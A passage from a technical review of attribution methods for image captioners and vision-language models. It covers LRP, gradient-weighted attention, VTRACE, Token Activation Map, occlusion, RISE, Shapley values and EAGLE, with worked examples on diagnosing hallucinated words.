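Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explain and Improve*, adapted LRP to captioners with recurrent networks, including one that used the visual sentinel of Lu and colleagues. At the attention step, they treated the weights as fixed numbers and passed relevance only through the features being averaged. For each word, their method scored every pixel and every earlier word of the caption. The word scores, which an attention map does not provide, can show that "field" depended heavily on "sitting in the grass in a". Deleting the three highest-scoring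 earlier words lowered the target word's probability more than random deletions did.

They then looked at six examples of invented words. In five, the map for the invented word contained more negative relevance, which suggests that the captioner wrote the word because of the text, despite the evidence in the image. In the sixth, the captioner wrote "banana" for a yellow frisbee that a man was holding, and the map gave the frisbee positive relevance. This kind of error comes from misreading the image, so the word looks well supported.

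To measure how well the maps separate correct words from invented ones, Sun and colleagues took the 20 most frequent object words in captions for Flickr30K, a collection of photographs. The captioner used these words correctly 1,027 times and wrongly 715 times. The best statistic from an LRP map was its 5% quantile, the value that only the lowest 5% of pixels fall below. Its AUC was 0.602, meaning that a random correct word scored higher than a random wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The captioner's own sentinel gate, which needs no backward pass, reached 0.6005. Because the researchers tried 20 combinations (four statistics on the maps of five methods), a lead of about 0.002 for the best one is no evidence that LRP adds anything here.

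They had more success using relevance in training. For each content word, they computed the relevance of the features entering the captioner's last layer, rescaled it to between −1 and 1, and added 1 to get weights between 0 and 2. Multiplying the features by these weights can double a supporting feature and remove an opposing one. The captioner then predicted the word again from the reweighted features, and they trained it on that prediction for one pass through the training data. The models they compared it with got the same extra training without the reweighting.

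On Flickr30K, precision on frequent object words rose in all eight versions of the captioners, by 0.5 to 4.3 points, with the largest gain from 60.7 to 65.0. On COCO, which has more data and a more balanced vocabulary, it rose in five of eight versions and fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points in the others. Scores for whole captions did not improve, and two of the COCO captioners lost about four points on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions. The gains provide little evidence about whether the pixel maps are right, because the training used only the last layer's relevance.

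Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara (2022), in *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*, turned to captioners built from transformers, the kind of network that VLMs also use. They wanted to know whether a captioner draws on the right object when it names it, or somewhat earlier. At each step $\tau$ they found the image region with the highest attribution and took the label $c_\tau$ that an object detector gave it. For each noun $w_t$ in the caption, their grounding score looks for the best match among the current step and the $\delta$ steps before it. With $N$ as the set of steps that produce a noun, the average is

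$$\mathrm{GroundingScore}(\delta) = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{t \in N} \; \max_{t-\delta \le \tau \le t} \mathrm{sim}(w_t, c_\tau)$$

where sim compares the meanings of the two words using word vectors. In one caption the model drew on the skis one word before it wrote "skis", so the caption scored 88.8% with $\delta = 0$ and 100% with $\delta = 1$. In another it wrote "city" while its top region was a single building, and no value of $\delta$ brought the score to 100%.

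The score depends heavily on the attribution method. For one captioner, M² Transformer, it was 80.2 with plain gradients, 75.0 with Integrated Gradients and 71.3 with guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only non-negative gradients. A lower score does not necessarily mean worse captions. When Cornia and colleagues replaced the detector's features with those of a vision transformer, the plain-gradient score fell to 70.0, but CIDEr barely changed and the captions covered slightly more of the objects in the picture. The similarity measure would also give partial credit to an invented "fork" whose top region is a knife, the kind of error that matters most here.

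Before either of these studies, Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, examined how much each word depends on the image at all. They measured the gradient of each word's probability with respect to the image in four recurrent captioners. These models received the image as a single vector, so the study produced no heatmaps. In nine-word captions, the gradient peaked at the second and last words, which were mostly nouns. The last word was a noun more often than the second, yet it was less sensitive to the image. Tanti and colleagues concluded that as the caption grows, the preceding text becomes more predictive of the next word, and some of these networks also lose visual information.

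The output was about ten times as sensitive to the previous word as to the image. That ratio should be treated with caution, because a gradient depends on the scale of the input, and word and image vectors may have different scales. Tanti and colleagues also tested the peaks at nouns without gradients. When they swapped the image for a very different one and kept the caption fixed, the output again tended to change most at the nouns.

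### Gradients on attention

Current VLMs are much deeper than these captioners. One way to handle this is to weight attention by its gradient, a rule that Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021. For layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, let $A^{(\ell,h)}$ be the attention weights of head $h$. The rule multiplies each weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to it, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads. It then adds the result to a running table $R$ of how much each position depends on every other:

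$$\bar{E}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\Big(0, \; \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\Big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{E}^{(\ell)} R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If a head gives the plate a weight of 0.5, and the gradient of that weight is 0.2 for "fork" and −0.1 for "spoon", the plate gets 0.1 in the "fork" map and 0 in the "spoon" map.

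Unlike a plain attention map, the resulting map is specific to the word and takes the values into account. The gradient for the attention weight on a patch depends on the size of that patch's value, so an attention sink with a tiny value will usually get a small gradient and fade from the map.

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, applied the rule to a deep VLM, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and found that noise from the early layers obscured the maps. Using only the last 12 layers improved them. GLIMPSE, Shen's own method, gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. It also weights each layer by the size of its gradients and by a factor that grows with depth. Finally, it combines the maps of all the words in an answer into one, weighting each word in proportion to the model's confidence in it times its relevance to the prompt.

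The depth factor matters most. The rank correlation between GLIMPSE's maps and maps of where people looked for the answer was 0.25 with it and −0.17 without it. Shen reports the settings that scored best, so the choice of layers partly reflects what made the maps resemble human attention. The advice on presentation shapes the maps further, with an instruction asking the model to locate the important regions before it answers and a light blur for "additional aesthetic refinement". The instruction changes the input, so the map no longer explains the answer the model would have given to the original question.

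Weighting by confidence can hide a wrong word from someone checking a description. Asked what was in some dishes, the model listed several foods, including noodles that were not there. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region with nothing resembling noodles, which is a useful warning. But the model was not very confident about the word, so GLIMPSE gave it little weight in the combined map. Someone who looked only at that map would mainly see the evidence for the other foods, so a reader checking a particular word needs the map for that word.

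GLIMPSE's gradient-based maps take a lot of computation because the method needs one backward pass per generated token. *FastRM* (2024) trains a smaller model to approximate gradient-based maps with less computation, but this adds a second possible source of error, because the smaller model may approximate them badly.

### Where in the network to look

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) adapted Grad-CAM to VLMs in *From Redundancy to Relevance* and called the method LLaVA-CAM. They sum the logits of all the tokens in the answer, take the gradient of the sum, and weight the channels as Grad-CAM does. They then average the maps over several copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the result less sensitive to the exact pixel values of the image. Because the logits are summed, the map is for the whole answer. To get a map for a single word such as "fork", a researcher has to use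 that word's logit alone.

Their main result was that, in LLaVA-1.5, the maps concentrated on relevant regions in the early layers and scattered in later ones. To check this, the researchers hid all 576 image tokens from a given layer onwards and looked for the earliest layer at which this no longer reduced accuracy. It was around layer 12 of 32 for science questions, layer 18 for questions about text in images and layer 24 for yes-or-no questions about objects. For captioning, too, the maps scattered only in the deeper layers.

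This fits poorly with GLIMPSE's emphasis on late layers, although the models and tasks differ. The text positions may already contain the necessary image information by the late layers. In that case, a Grad-CAM map taken there would describe patches that the model no longer uses.

LRP doesn't require picking a layer because it passes relevance through all of them. This was difficult to do in transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules inside the attention blocks but left out the feed-forward block, the other main component of each layer.

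AttnLRP, introduced in 2024, covers both, and it also passes relevance through the attention weights that Sun and colleagues had held fixed. This matters if the raised hand affected "fork" by changing which patches the model read. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses the method for forecasting models, gives an efficient form of it. If $\widetilde{\nabla}_x z$ is a gradient computed with LRP's rules in place of some of the ordinary derivatives, the relevance of the input $x$ is

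$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

and one backward pass is enough for one word.

### Following influence through earlier words

In the example, the hand may have affected "fork" mainly through the word "eating". In *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues introduced VTRACE, which is meant to account for such indirect effects. They designed it for VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer, where most of the visual evidence may reach the answer through intermediate words.

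VTRACE first scores how much each position $i$ contributes directly to each later position $j$. At layer $\ell$, let $\Delta_j$ be what the attention block adds to position $j$. Let $\tilde{f}_i$ be what a head reads from position $i$, minus the average for all inputs of the same kind (image or text). The score measures how far the two point in the same direction, weighted by attention and averaged over the $L$ layers:

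$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\max\Big(0, \; \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)} \big\langle \tilde{f}_i^{(\ell,h)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \big\rangle\Big)}{\big\|\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big\|}$$

Subtracting the average removes what all patches have in common, so a patch scores only for what sets it apart. The method then divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat{W}$, and adds up all the paths from one position to another. A path with two steps contributes the product of its two scores, and a number $\gamma$ controls how much longer paths count:

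$$R = \gamma \hat{W} + \gamma^2 \hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \hat{W}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the hand contributes 0.1 to "fork" directly and 0.5 to "eating", and "eating" contributes 0.6 to "fork". With $\gamma = 1$, the total from the hand to "fork" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, and three quarters of it passes through "eating".

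In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap, and the model's reasoning mentioned "wearing" and "badge" before its answer. The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

VTRACE also rebalances the image against the text, because earlier methods tended to rank option letters and punctuation above the patches that mattered. Yuan and colleagues blank out the image, the text and then both, and record how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls each time. Call the drops $D_{\mathcal{I}}$, $D_{\mathcal{T}}$ and $D_{\mathcal{I} \cup \mathcal{T}}$. The image's share of the credit is its Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result between contributors:

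$$\phi_{\mathcal{I}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{\mathcal{I}} + D_{\mathcal{I} \cup \mathcal{T}} - D_{\mathcal{T}}\big)$$

With drops of 2, 5 and 6, the image gets 1.5 and the text 4.5, so VTRACE scales the patch scores until they make up a quarter of the total. All patches change by the same factor, so their order in the heatmap doesn't change. This scaling lets a reader compare the image as a whole with the prompt.

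When the sum over paths multiplies 0.5 by 0.6, it assumes that whatever "eating" took from the hand is also what it passed on to "fork", though it could have passed on something else. Because $W$ averages over layers, the sum also includes routes that the network cannot take, such as a contribution that reaches a position in layer 30 and leaves it in layer 2. The score for the hand and "eating" describes what the model's internal state at that word drew from the hand. It doesn't show whether the hand made the model choose "eating", because the model chose the word one position earlier. Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of visual reasoning questions and have not yet shown how well it works on free descriptions.

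### Token Activation Map

In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, the influence of earlier words on a later word's map. In a caption that mentioned a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. Across many pairs of words, the more closely two words were related in the text, the more similar their maps were. Li and colleagues regard this overlap as interference and try to remove it with Token Activation Map (TAM), a method that needs no gradients.

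For every token in its vocabulary, a VLM stores a vector of output weights. The token's logit at some position is the dot product of those weights with the model's final internal state there. TAM does the same at the image patches. If $f_j$ is the final state of patch $j$ and $u_w$ holds the output weights of word $w$, the raw map is

$$a_j = \max(0, \; f_j \cdot u_w)$$

The next step estimates the interference. Each earlier token $k$, in the prompt or the description, has a raw map $a^{(k)}$ of its own. TAM measures how relevant that token is to $w$ by taking the dot product of the final state at its position with $u_w$, again replacing negative values with zero. With $r_k$ for the result, the interference at patch $j$ is a weighted average of the earlier maps:

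$$e_j = \sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_m r_m}\, a_j^{(k)}$$

If an earlier token is the same as $w$, TAM sets its relevance to zero, so that a second "fork" does not erase itself. It then picks the scale $s$ that makes $s e$ fit the raw map as closely as possible by least squares, and subtracts:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sum_j e_j^2}, \qquad \bar{a}_j = \max(0, \; a_j - s e_j)$$

For example, a photograph that does contain a fork might have one patch on the plate and one on the fork. The raw scores for "fork" might be 0.6 on the plate and 0.8 on the fork, with interference, mostly from "plate", of 0.9 and 0.1. The scale for the interference is then (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.62 / 0.82 ≈ 0.76. Subtracting the scaled interference gives 0.6 − 0.68 on the plate, which is negative and becomes 0, and 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72 on the fork, so only the fork remains highlighted.

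Before setting negative values to zero, TAM also filters the map to remove isolated bright or dark patches. It sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and takes a weighted average that favours the middle ones. Finally, it puts the image patches and the earlier words on one scale, so a reader can see whether "fork" relates more to the picture or to the text.

### Does the subtraction find the cause?

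Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", and the map for "fork" does look better afterwards. But TAM treats whatever two related words have in common as interference, and for an invented word the shared part may be the whole explanation. In the photograph with no fork, the plate may well have led the model to write "fork". If so, TAM would remove a cause of the word from its map because "plate" appeared earlier in the sentence.

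A more basic limitation is that the raw map doesn't measure how much a patch influenced a word. The map uses each patch's state after the final layer, but patches affect later words only through attention inside the layers. Changing that final state would leave "fork" exactly as probable as before. The raw map therefore shows which patches resemble the word in the model's internal representation, which may go along with influence. When the image comes before the prompt, as it usually does, the patch states also don't depend on the description. The raw map for "fork" would be the same if the model had written "spoon", and only the subtraction takes the sentence into account.

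Li and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the method tidies the maps. They compared the maps from Qwen2-VL-2B with outlines of the named objects in COCO photographs, and checked whether words such as "the" and "and" had blank maps, as they should. The subtraction alone raised the overlap with objects from 21.2% to 22.4% and the score for blank maps from 51.9% to 69.0%, so its main effect was to reduce the highlighting in maps of words that refer to nothing visible. Adding the filter raised the overlap to 27.4%.

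Li and colleagues acknowledge that both measures test plausibility. They consider perturbation tests of faithfulness unsuitable for VLMs because altering the image changes the text. In their placebo test, replacing the target word's map with that of a random earlier word reduced overlap with the object to 6.2%. This shows that the map for "fork" is specific to that word, but a detector that had no part in writing the caption would pass the same test.

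TAM is still useful for finding where a named object is, and it needs no extra runs of the model. Its maps can also help a developer see that a model located an object but got facts about it wrong. Because TAM never changes the image, it cannot test what the word depended on. To find out whether the plate led to "fork", someone has to hide the plate and score the word again.

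## What do we learn by changing the image and scoring the words again?

A researcher who suspects that the plate led the model to write "fork" can test this by hiding the plate, keeping the words "a man eating with a" in place, and having the model compute the probability of "fork" again. If the probability falls, something in the hidden area was supporting the word. This is an intervention, since the researcher changes the input and observes the output instead of reading attention weights or gradients from a single run.

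Many of these methods are also black-box. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that outsiders can run many strong models but not look inside them, so changing the image is more realistic than computing gradients. The user still needs the word's probability, which not every service reports.

The result depends on how large a piece of the image the researcher chooses, whether they hide that piece or show it on its own, and what they put in the hidden area.

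### Hiding part of the picture

The simplest version is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the researchers slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the classifier recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. With fixed-prefix scoring, the same test works for one word of a description. If $I_{\setminus r}$ is the image with region $r$ hidden, the region's score is

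$$s_r = \log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid I_{\setminus r}, q, y_{<t})$$

An 8 × 8 grid takes 65 runs of the model, one for each cell and one for the intact image.

Squares rarely match the outlines of objects in a picture. A small square may cover only part of the plate, so the model can still recognise it from the rest, while a large one may hide both the plate and the hand. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore intervenes on whole anatomical regions, and uses black patches of 8 × 8 pixels only for the older methods it compares against. Other researchers use superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

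Whatever fills the hole becomes part of the new image. A grey square has sharp edges and may look like an object. On a chest X-ray, where air looks dark, a black patch could look like a finding. Blur avoids hard edges but leaves the rough colours and layout, so a large object may remain recognisable. An inpainting model, which fills a hole with realistic content, produces the most natural picture, but it predicts what is missing from the surroundings, as the VLM does. If the researcher hides the man's hand, the model may add another hand at the end of his arm, leaving the probability of "fork" unchanged. It may even add a fork if the researcher hides the space beside the plate.

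Xing and colleagues compared three fillers for the missing pixels when making maps for LLaVA-1.5's answers. To score each map, they started with an image without visual information, restored pixels starting with those the map rated highest, and measured how quickly the answer's probability recovered. On MMVP, a set of questions about images that a common vision encoder confuses, maps made with a blurred copy scored 0.81, compared with 0.70 for random noise and 0.64 for a blank image. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which also needs a filler. Even so, the choice of filler can noticeably change the map for the same model and question.

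The stage at which content is removed also matters. To test VTRACE, Yuan and colleagues blurred the pixels and reran the vision encoder on each altered image, keeping the model's generated text fixed. Removing patch vectors after the encoder would take less computation, but by then the neighbouring patches may already contain information about the removed content.

### Taking a region away or showing it alone

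Occlusion tests whether a region is necessary for a word. Showing the region alone tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give very different maps. Here are some invented probabilities for "fork", with everything else in the photograph blurred:

| Visible regions | Probability of "fork" |
|---|---|
| Neither hand nor plate | 0.50 |
| Hand only | 0.58 |
| Plate only | 0.58 |
| Hand and plate | 0.60 |

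Hiding either the hand or the plate lowers the probability by only 0.02, because the other is still visible. An occlusion map would therefore be almost blank, although the two regions together raise the probability by 0.10. Showing either region alone raises it by 0.08, so a test of sufficiency finds both. But that test would miss both if the model needed the hand and the plate together to infer a meal, because showing either one alone would then have no effect.

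Ramanishka and colleagues used a test of sufficiency to study whether a captioner's "woman" came from the image or from the start of the sentence. For photographs, their vision network produced an 8 × 8 grid of vectors. They gave the captioner one vector at a time, kept the sentence fixed, and recorded the probability $q_i(w)$ of each word $w$ given only region $i$. The loss for that region is

$$\mathrm{Loss}(i, w) = \log \frac{1}{q_i(w)}$$

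so a region that makes the word likely has a loss near zero. If "woman" had a low loss for every region, including patches of sky, the words before it would probably be enough to produce it. If the loss were low only where the woman stood, the image would be doing the work. The raw losses can therefore help answer the original question. The finished heatmap can't, because the rescaling for display hides whether they were all low or all high.

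The maps revealed some mistakes. In one video, the captioner wrote "a woman is skating on the snow", and the map for "skating" fell mostly on the snow, with little on the person. Ramanishka and colleagues suggest this could explain the error. In a photograph of a woman "in a red and white outfit", the map for "red" was on the cyclist and the map for "white" was elsewhere.

The method located objects only slightly better than always choosing the centre of the photograph. The brightest point fell inside the annotated box for 50.1% of noun phrases, compared with 49.2% for the centre. The method did better than the centre for animals (69.0% against 59.9%) and worse for people (60.1% against 64.7%). The researchers fed the model captions written by people, so some of the words may be ones the model would never have produced.

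### Testing a region in many combinations

Another way to handle overlapping evidence is to test each region with many different parts of the image visible. *RISE* (2018) does this with random masks. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the procedure, it draws a coarse random mask, enlarges it to the size of the image and shifts it slightly, then repeats this many times. Ignoring the soft edges that enlarging creates, a pixel's score is the average output over the runs in which that pixel was visible. With $m$ for the mask and $f$ for the probability of the word,

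$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

In the example, if each region is visible half the time, the hand scores (0.58 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.59. A region with no effect, such as a patch of wall, scores the average of all four rows, 0.565, rather than zero. The map ranks the hand above the wall, but the difference is small enough for chance to hide it unless there are many masks. *AnswerMap* (2026), a paper on a method that takes less compute, puts the number of runs needed for a RISE map at 4,000 to 8,000. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* gave RISE 64 masks per image and hid half the patches in each, so every patch's score rested on only about 32 runs, which makes RISE a weak competitor in that paper.

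The Shapley value, which VTRACE uses to divide credit between image and text, can also divide it between regions. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ regions and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of region $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which the regions could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

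The hand adds 0.08 when it appears first and 0.02 when it appears after the plate, so its value is 0.05. The plate's value is also 0.05, and the two add up to the full rise of 0.10. With two regions, the Shapley value is the average of how much a region adds alone and how much the score drops when it is removed.

Testing every combination of $M$ regions is difficult because there are $2^M$ of them. In *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of regions by deriving them from the model's vision network. They factorised the network's internal values into about ten patterns, turned each pattern into a mask over the image, and added one more mask for whatever was left. Some masks matched a face, a glass or a shirt, while others followed edges and corners. Eleven regions give 2,048 combinations,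 few enough to test them all. With a grid of 16, 64 or 256 squares, the same 2,048 runs would cover only a sample of the combinations, so the Shapley values would be estimates, which the researchers warn easily become unreliable.

Their other aim was to explain a whole caption with one map. For each altered image, the model writes a new caption. A language model turns the original and new captions into vectors that represent their meaning, and the distance between the vectors measures the change. Unlike fixed-prefix scoring, this method can credit a region for changing the whole sentence. If hiding the hand makes the model write "a man sitting at a table", the hand gets credit for the whole change, including the loss of "eating". But a single number can hide a small error. "A man eating with a fork" and "a man eating with a spoon" mean nearly the same thing, so a region that determines which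 one the model writes would probably get a low score.

Cafagna and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps. They recruited 14 AI researchers who knew explanation methods, and used 40 images with questions and the model's answers, not free captions. Each participant saw every image once, with a map made from either the model's own regions or a grid. They rated three statements from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement), so lower scores are better:

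| The highlighted areas… | Model's own regions | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| are detailed enough to understand how the model produced the text | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| cover everything relevant to the text | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| make me feel that I understand how the system decides | 2.32 | 2.51 |

The differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings (standard deviations of about 1.4), and the raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Participants never judged an answer without a map, so the study can't show whether the maps helped them. The ratings also barely correlated with how closely the model's text matched human captions. People were roughly as satisfied with maps of poor answers as with maps of good ones, which is a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence that a map helps catch errors.

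### Choosing the words that depend on the image

Xing and colleagues also wanted one map for a whole answer, but they kept the text fixed and left out the words that the image hardly affects. They select words by their log-likelihood ratio, using a fully blurred copy as the altered image. Suppose a new photograph shows a man at dinner with a dog beside him, and the model mentions a dog and a fork. Blurring lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.02 and that of "fork" from 0.60 to 0.45:

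$$\log \frac{0.80}{0.02} \approx 3.7, \qquad \log \frac{0.60}{0.45} \approx 0.29$$

With a threshold of 1, "dog" stays and "fork" drops out. Xing and colleagues always exclude the first token because it often determines the structure of the sentence. The score $f$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the remaining words.

The next step looks for the part of the image that matters most to $f$. Instead of testing regions one by one, the method adjusts a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 at every location. Where the mask is 1, the photograph shows through, and where it is 0, the blurred copy $\tilde{I}$ replaces it:

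$$\Phi(M) = I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1 - M)$$

The optimiser then searches for the mask that minimises

$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1 - M)) + g(M)$$

The first term tests necessity by rewarding blur over the parts of the image that the words depend on. The second tests sufficiency by rewarding a blurred area that would support the words if only that area were sharp. The penalty $g$ keeps the blurred area small and smooth, and includes an extra term that fades during the search and makes it less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The finished heatmap highlights the places where $M$ is low, which for "dog" should be the dog.

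An earlier version of this technique used separate masks for the two goals and scored slightly better on most measures, but it took 19.1 seconds per example, versus 7.4 for the single mask. Because the method changes the image before any encoder processes it, it works on models with several encoders or resolutions. The optimiser needs gradients, so the method isn't black-box.

Selecting which words to score made only a small difference in Xing and colleagues' MMVP test. When they used the probability of the whole answer instead, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.78, a much smaller drop than the one from a blank filler. Their answers were short, though, and selection may matter more for long descriptions, which have many more words that the image hardly affects.

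In a comparison of the models' maps, replacing the language model with a larger or smaller one changed the wording of answers but had no statistically significant effect on the highlighted regions (p = 0.12). Changing the vision encoders did have a significant effect on those regions (p = 0.0008). This fits the idea that the encoder largely determines which parts of a picture a model can use, although the non-significant result does not rule out an effect from the language model.

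The method is least useful for words like "fork", whose probability barely changes when the image is blurred. The optimiser then has little to work with, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail. For their comparisons, they kept only questions on which the image clearly mattered to every model, which left between 34% and 47% of the three multiple-choice datasets. Someone checking a description can't discard the words that depend little on the image, because some of the invented ones will be among them. The low ratio of 0.29 is itself useful information about "fork", and may be more useful than a map.

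### Searching for the regions behind a word

Chen and colleagues call their method EAGLE. It makes a map for any set of words the user picks, without gradients and without first filtering out the words that the image hardly affects. It divides the image into superpixels, 64 in the main setting, and scores sets of them in two ways. The insight score is the probability of the chosen words when only the set $S$ is visible. The necessity score is one minus their probability when everything except $S$ is visible. With $V$ for all the regions and $T$ for the positions of the chosen words, the sum is

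$$F(S) = \sum_{t \in T} \Big[ P(y_t \mid S, q, y_{<t}) + 1 - P(y_t \mid V \setminus S, q, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

There are too many possible sets to test them all, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It first picks the region with the highest $F$ on its own. It then adds whichever remaining region gives the highest $F$ together with those already picked, and repeats this until it has ranked every region.

In the table of invented probabilities, the hand alone scores 0.58 for insight and 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 for necessity, a total of 1.00. The plate has the same total, and an irrelevant patch of wall gets 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90. If the search takes the hand first, adding the plate raises the total to 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, while adding the wall leaves it at 1.00. The search therefore ranks the hand and the plate highest, although occlusion would have found almost nothing.

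For COCO photographs, Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM, the adaptation of Grad-CAM to VLMs, and with the mask of Xing and colleagues. Insertion reveals the highest-ranked regions first and measures how high the caption's probability is along the way, so higher is better. Deletion removes them first, so lower is better. Each cell gives the results for LLaVA-CAM, the optimised mask and EAGLE, in that order:

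| Model | Insertion | Deletion | GPU memory (GB) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.53 / 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.46 | 37 / 48 / 16 | 15 / 36 / 258 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.49 / 0.43 | 29 / 72 / 9 | 22 / 47 / 418 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.51 / 0.46 | 47 / 97 / 18 | 22 / 63 / 436 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.57 / 0.47 | 82 / 61 / 12 | 54 / 40 / 804 |

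EAGLE wins every comparison of insertion and deletion, but it has an advantage because it searches for the ranking that does best on those two tests. Adding up its insight scores over all the steps of the search gives the insertion result, and adding up its necessity scores gives the deletion result with the sign reversed. The results show that the search works well and that the other methods leave a lot of the image's measurable influence unexplained. They are weaker evidence that EAGLE would also win on a test it had not optimised for.

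One such test uses single words for objects that are actually in the picture. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the brightest point of EAGLE's map fell within the object's outline 74% of the time, compared with 60% for the optimised mask and 41% for Token Activation Map (TAM). The test measures plausibility, but the result is at least independent of EAGLE's search, which had no access to the outlines.

Chen and colleagues also ran EAGLE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each score alone. With only the insight score, its insertion result barely changed (0.698, compared with 0.701 for both scores), but its deletion result was worse (0.525, compared with 0.460). With only the necessity score, its deletion result barely changed (0.461), but its insertion result fell to 0.618. The regions that are sufficient to produce a caption are evidently not quite the same as the regions that are necessary for it.

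### How much of the word came from the image?

The ranking also provides a way to separate evidence from the language prior. Comparing a word's probability with and without the image can mislead, because the probability may rise as the first regions appear and fall again as later ones do. Chen and colleagues therefore follow it along the whole ranking. If $p_r$ is the word's probability with the top $r$ regions visible, the influence score is

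$$I_t = \sum_{r} \Big( p_r - \min_j p_j \Big)$$

Suppose an image has four regions. As they appear, the probability of "dog" rises from 0.10 to 0.60, 0.78 and 0.80, and the probability of "fork" rises from 0.46 to 0.52, 0.58 and 0.60. Each word's score adds up how far its probability is above its first value at each step, which gives 0 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.70 = 1.88 for "dog" and 0 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.32 for "fork". A word whose probability stays flat scores zero, which suggests that the word came from the text.

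The score can underestimate how much a word depends on the image, because the minimum covers only steps at which at least one region is visible. If the first region were the dog's face and immediately raised the probability of "dog" to 0.78, the sequence might be 0.78, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, with a score of just 0.06. The word would then seem to come from the language prior, even though it depended heavily on one region. This will be less common with 64 small superpixels, but it could happen for a small and distinctive object. Including the probability for an empty image in the minimum would fix it. The score is also a sum, so it grows with the number of regions, and scores from images with 64 and 36 regions aren't comparable.

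EAGLE's main practical problem is that it is slow. Ranking 64 regions means testing 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, and each set needs two altered images, one for each score. A map for a single word took 283 to 436 seconds, so checking ten words one by one would take roughly 45 to 75 minutes. Using 36 regions cuts the number of sets to 666 and lowers the insertion result only from 0.701 to 0.687, which many users may find acceptable. *PhaseWin* (2026) proposes a faster search to replace the greedy one and tests it on caption words, among other tasks. Even a good search has to run a large model many times, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* treats the number of runs as the main limit on this kind of explanation.

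### Resizing the image without hiding anything

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, change the image in a way that takes much less computation. Their method refines TAM, whose maps are often fragmented, partly because the borders between patches cut through objects at arbitrary places. They run the model on the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, which moves the borders. They make a map for the same word at each size, put the three maps on a common grid and average them. Averaging fades bright spots that appear at only one size and keeps those that appear at all three.

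They then subtract the influence of earlier words, as TAM does, but choose those words in nearly the opposite way. TAM gives the most weight to earlier words that are closely related to the target. Liang and colleagues compare the model's 50 likeliest candidates at each earlier position with its 50 likeliest candidates for the target, and call the overlap $r_k$. The map of earlier word $k$ then gets the weight

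$$\alpha_k = \frac{1 - r_k}{\sum_m (1 - r_m)}$$

so the least related words count most. The reasoning is that the map of a related word may contain real evidence for the target, which the subtraction should preserve. For "fork", the map of "a" or "with" would be a safer thing to subtract than the map of "knife".

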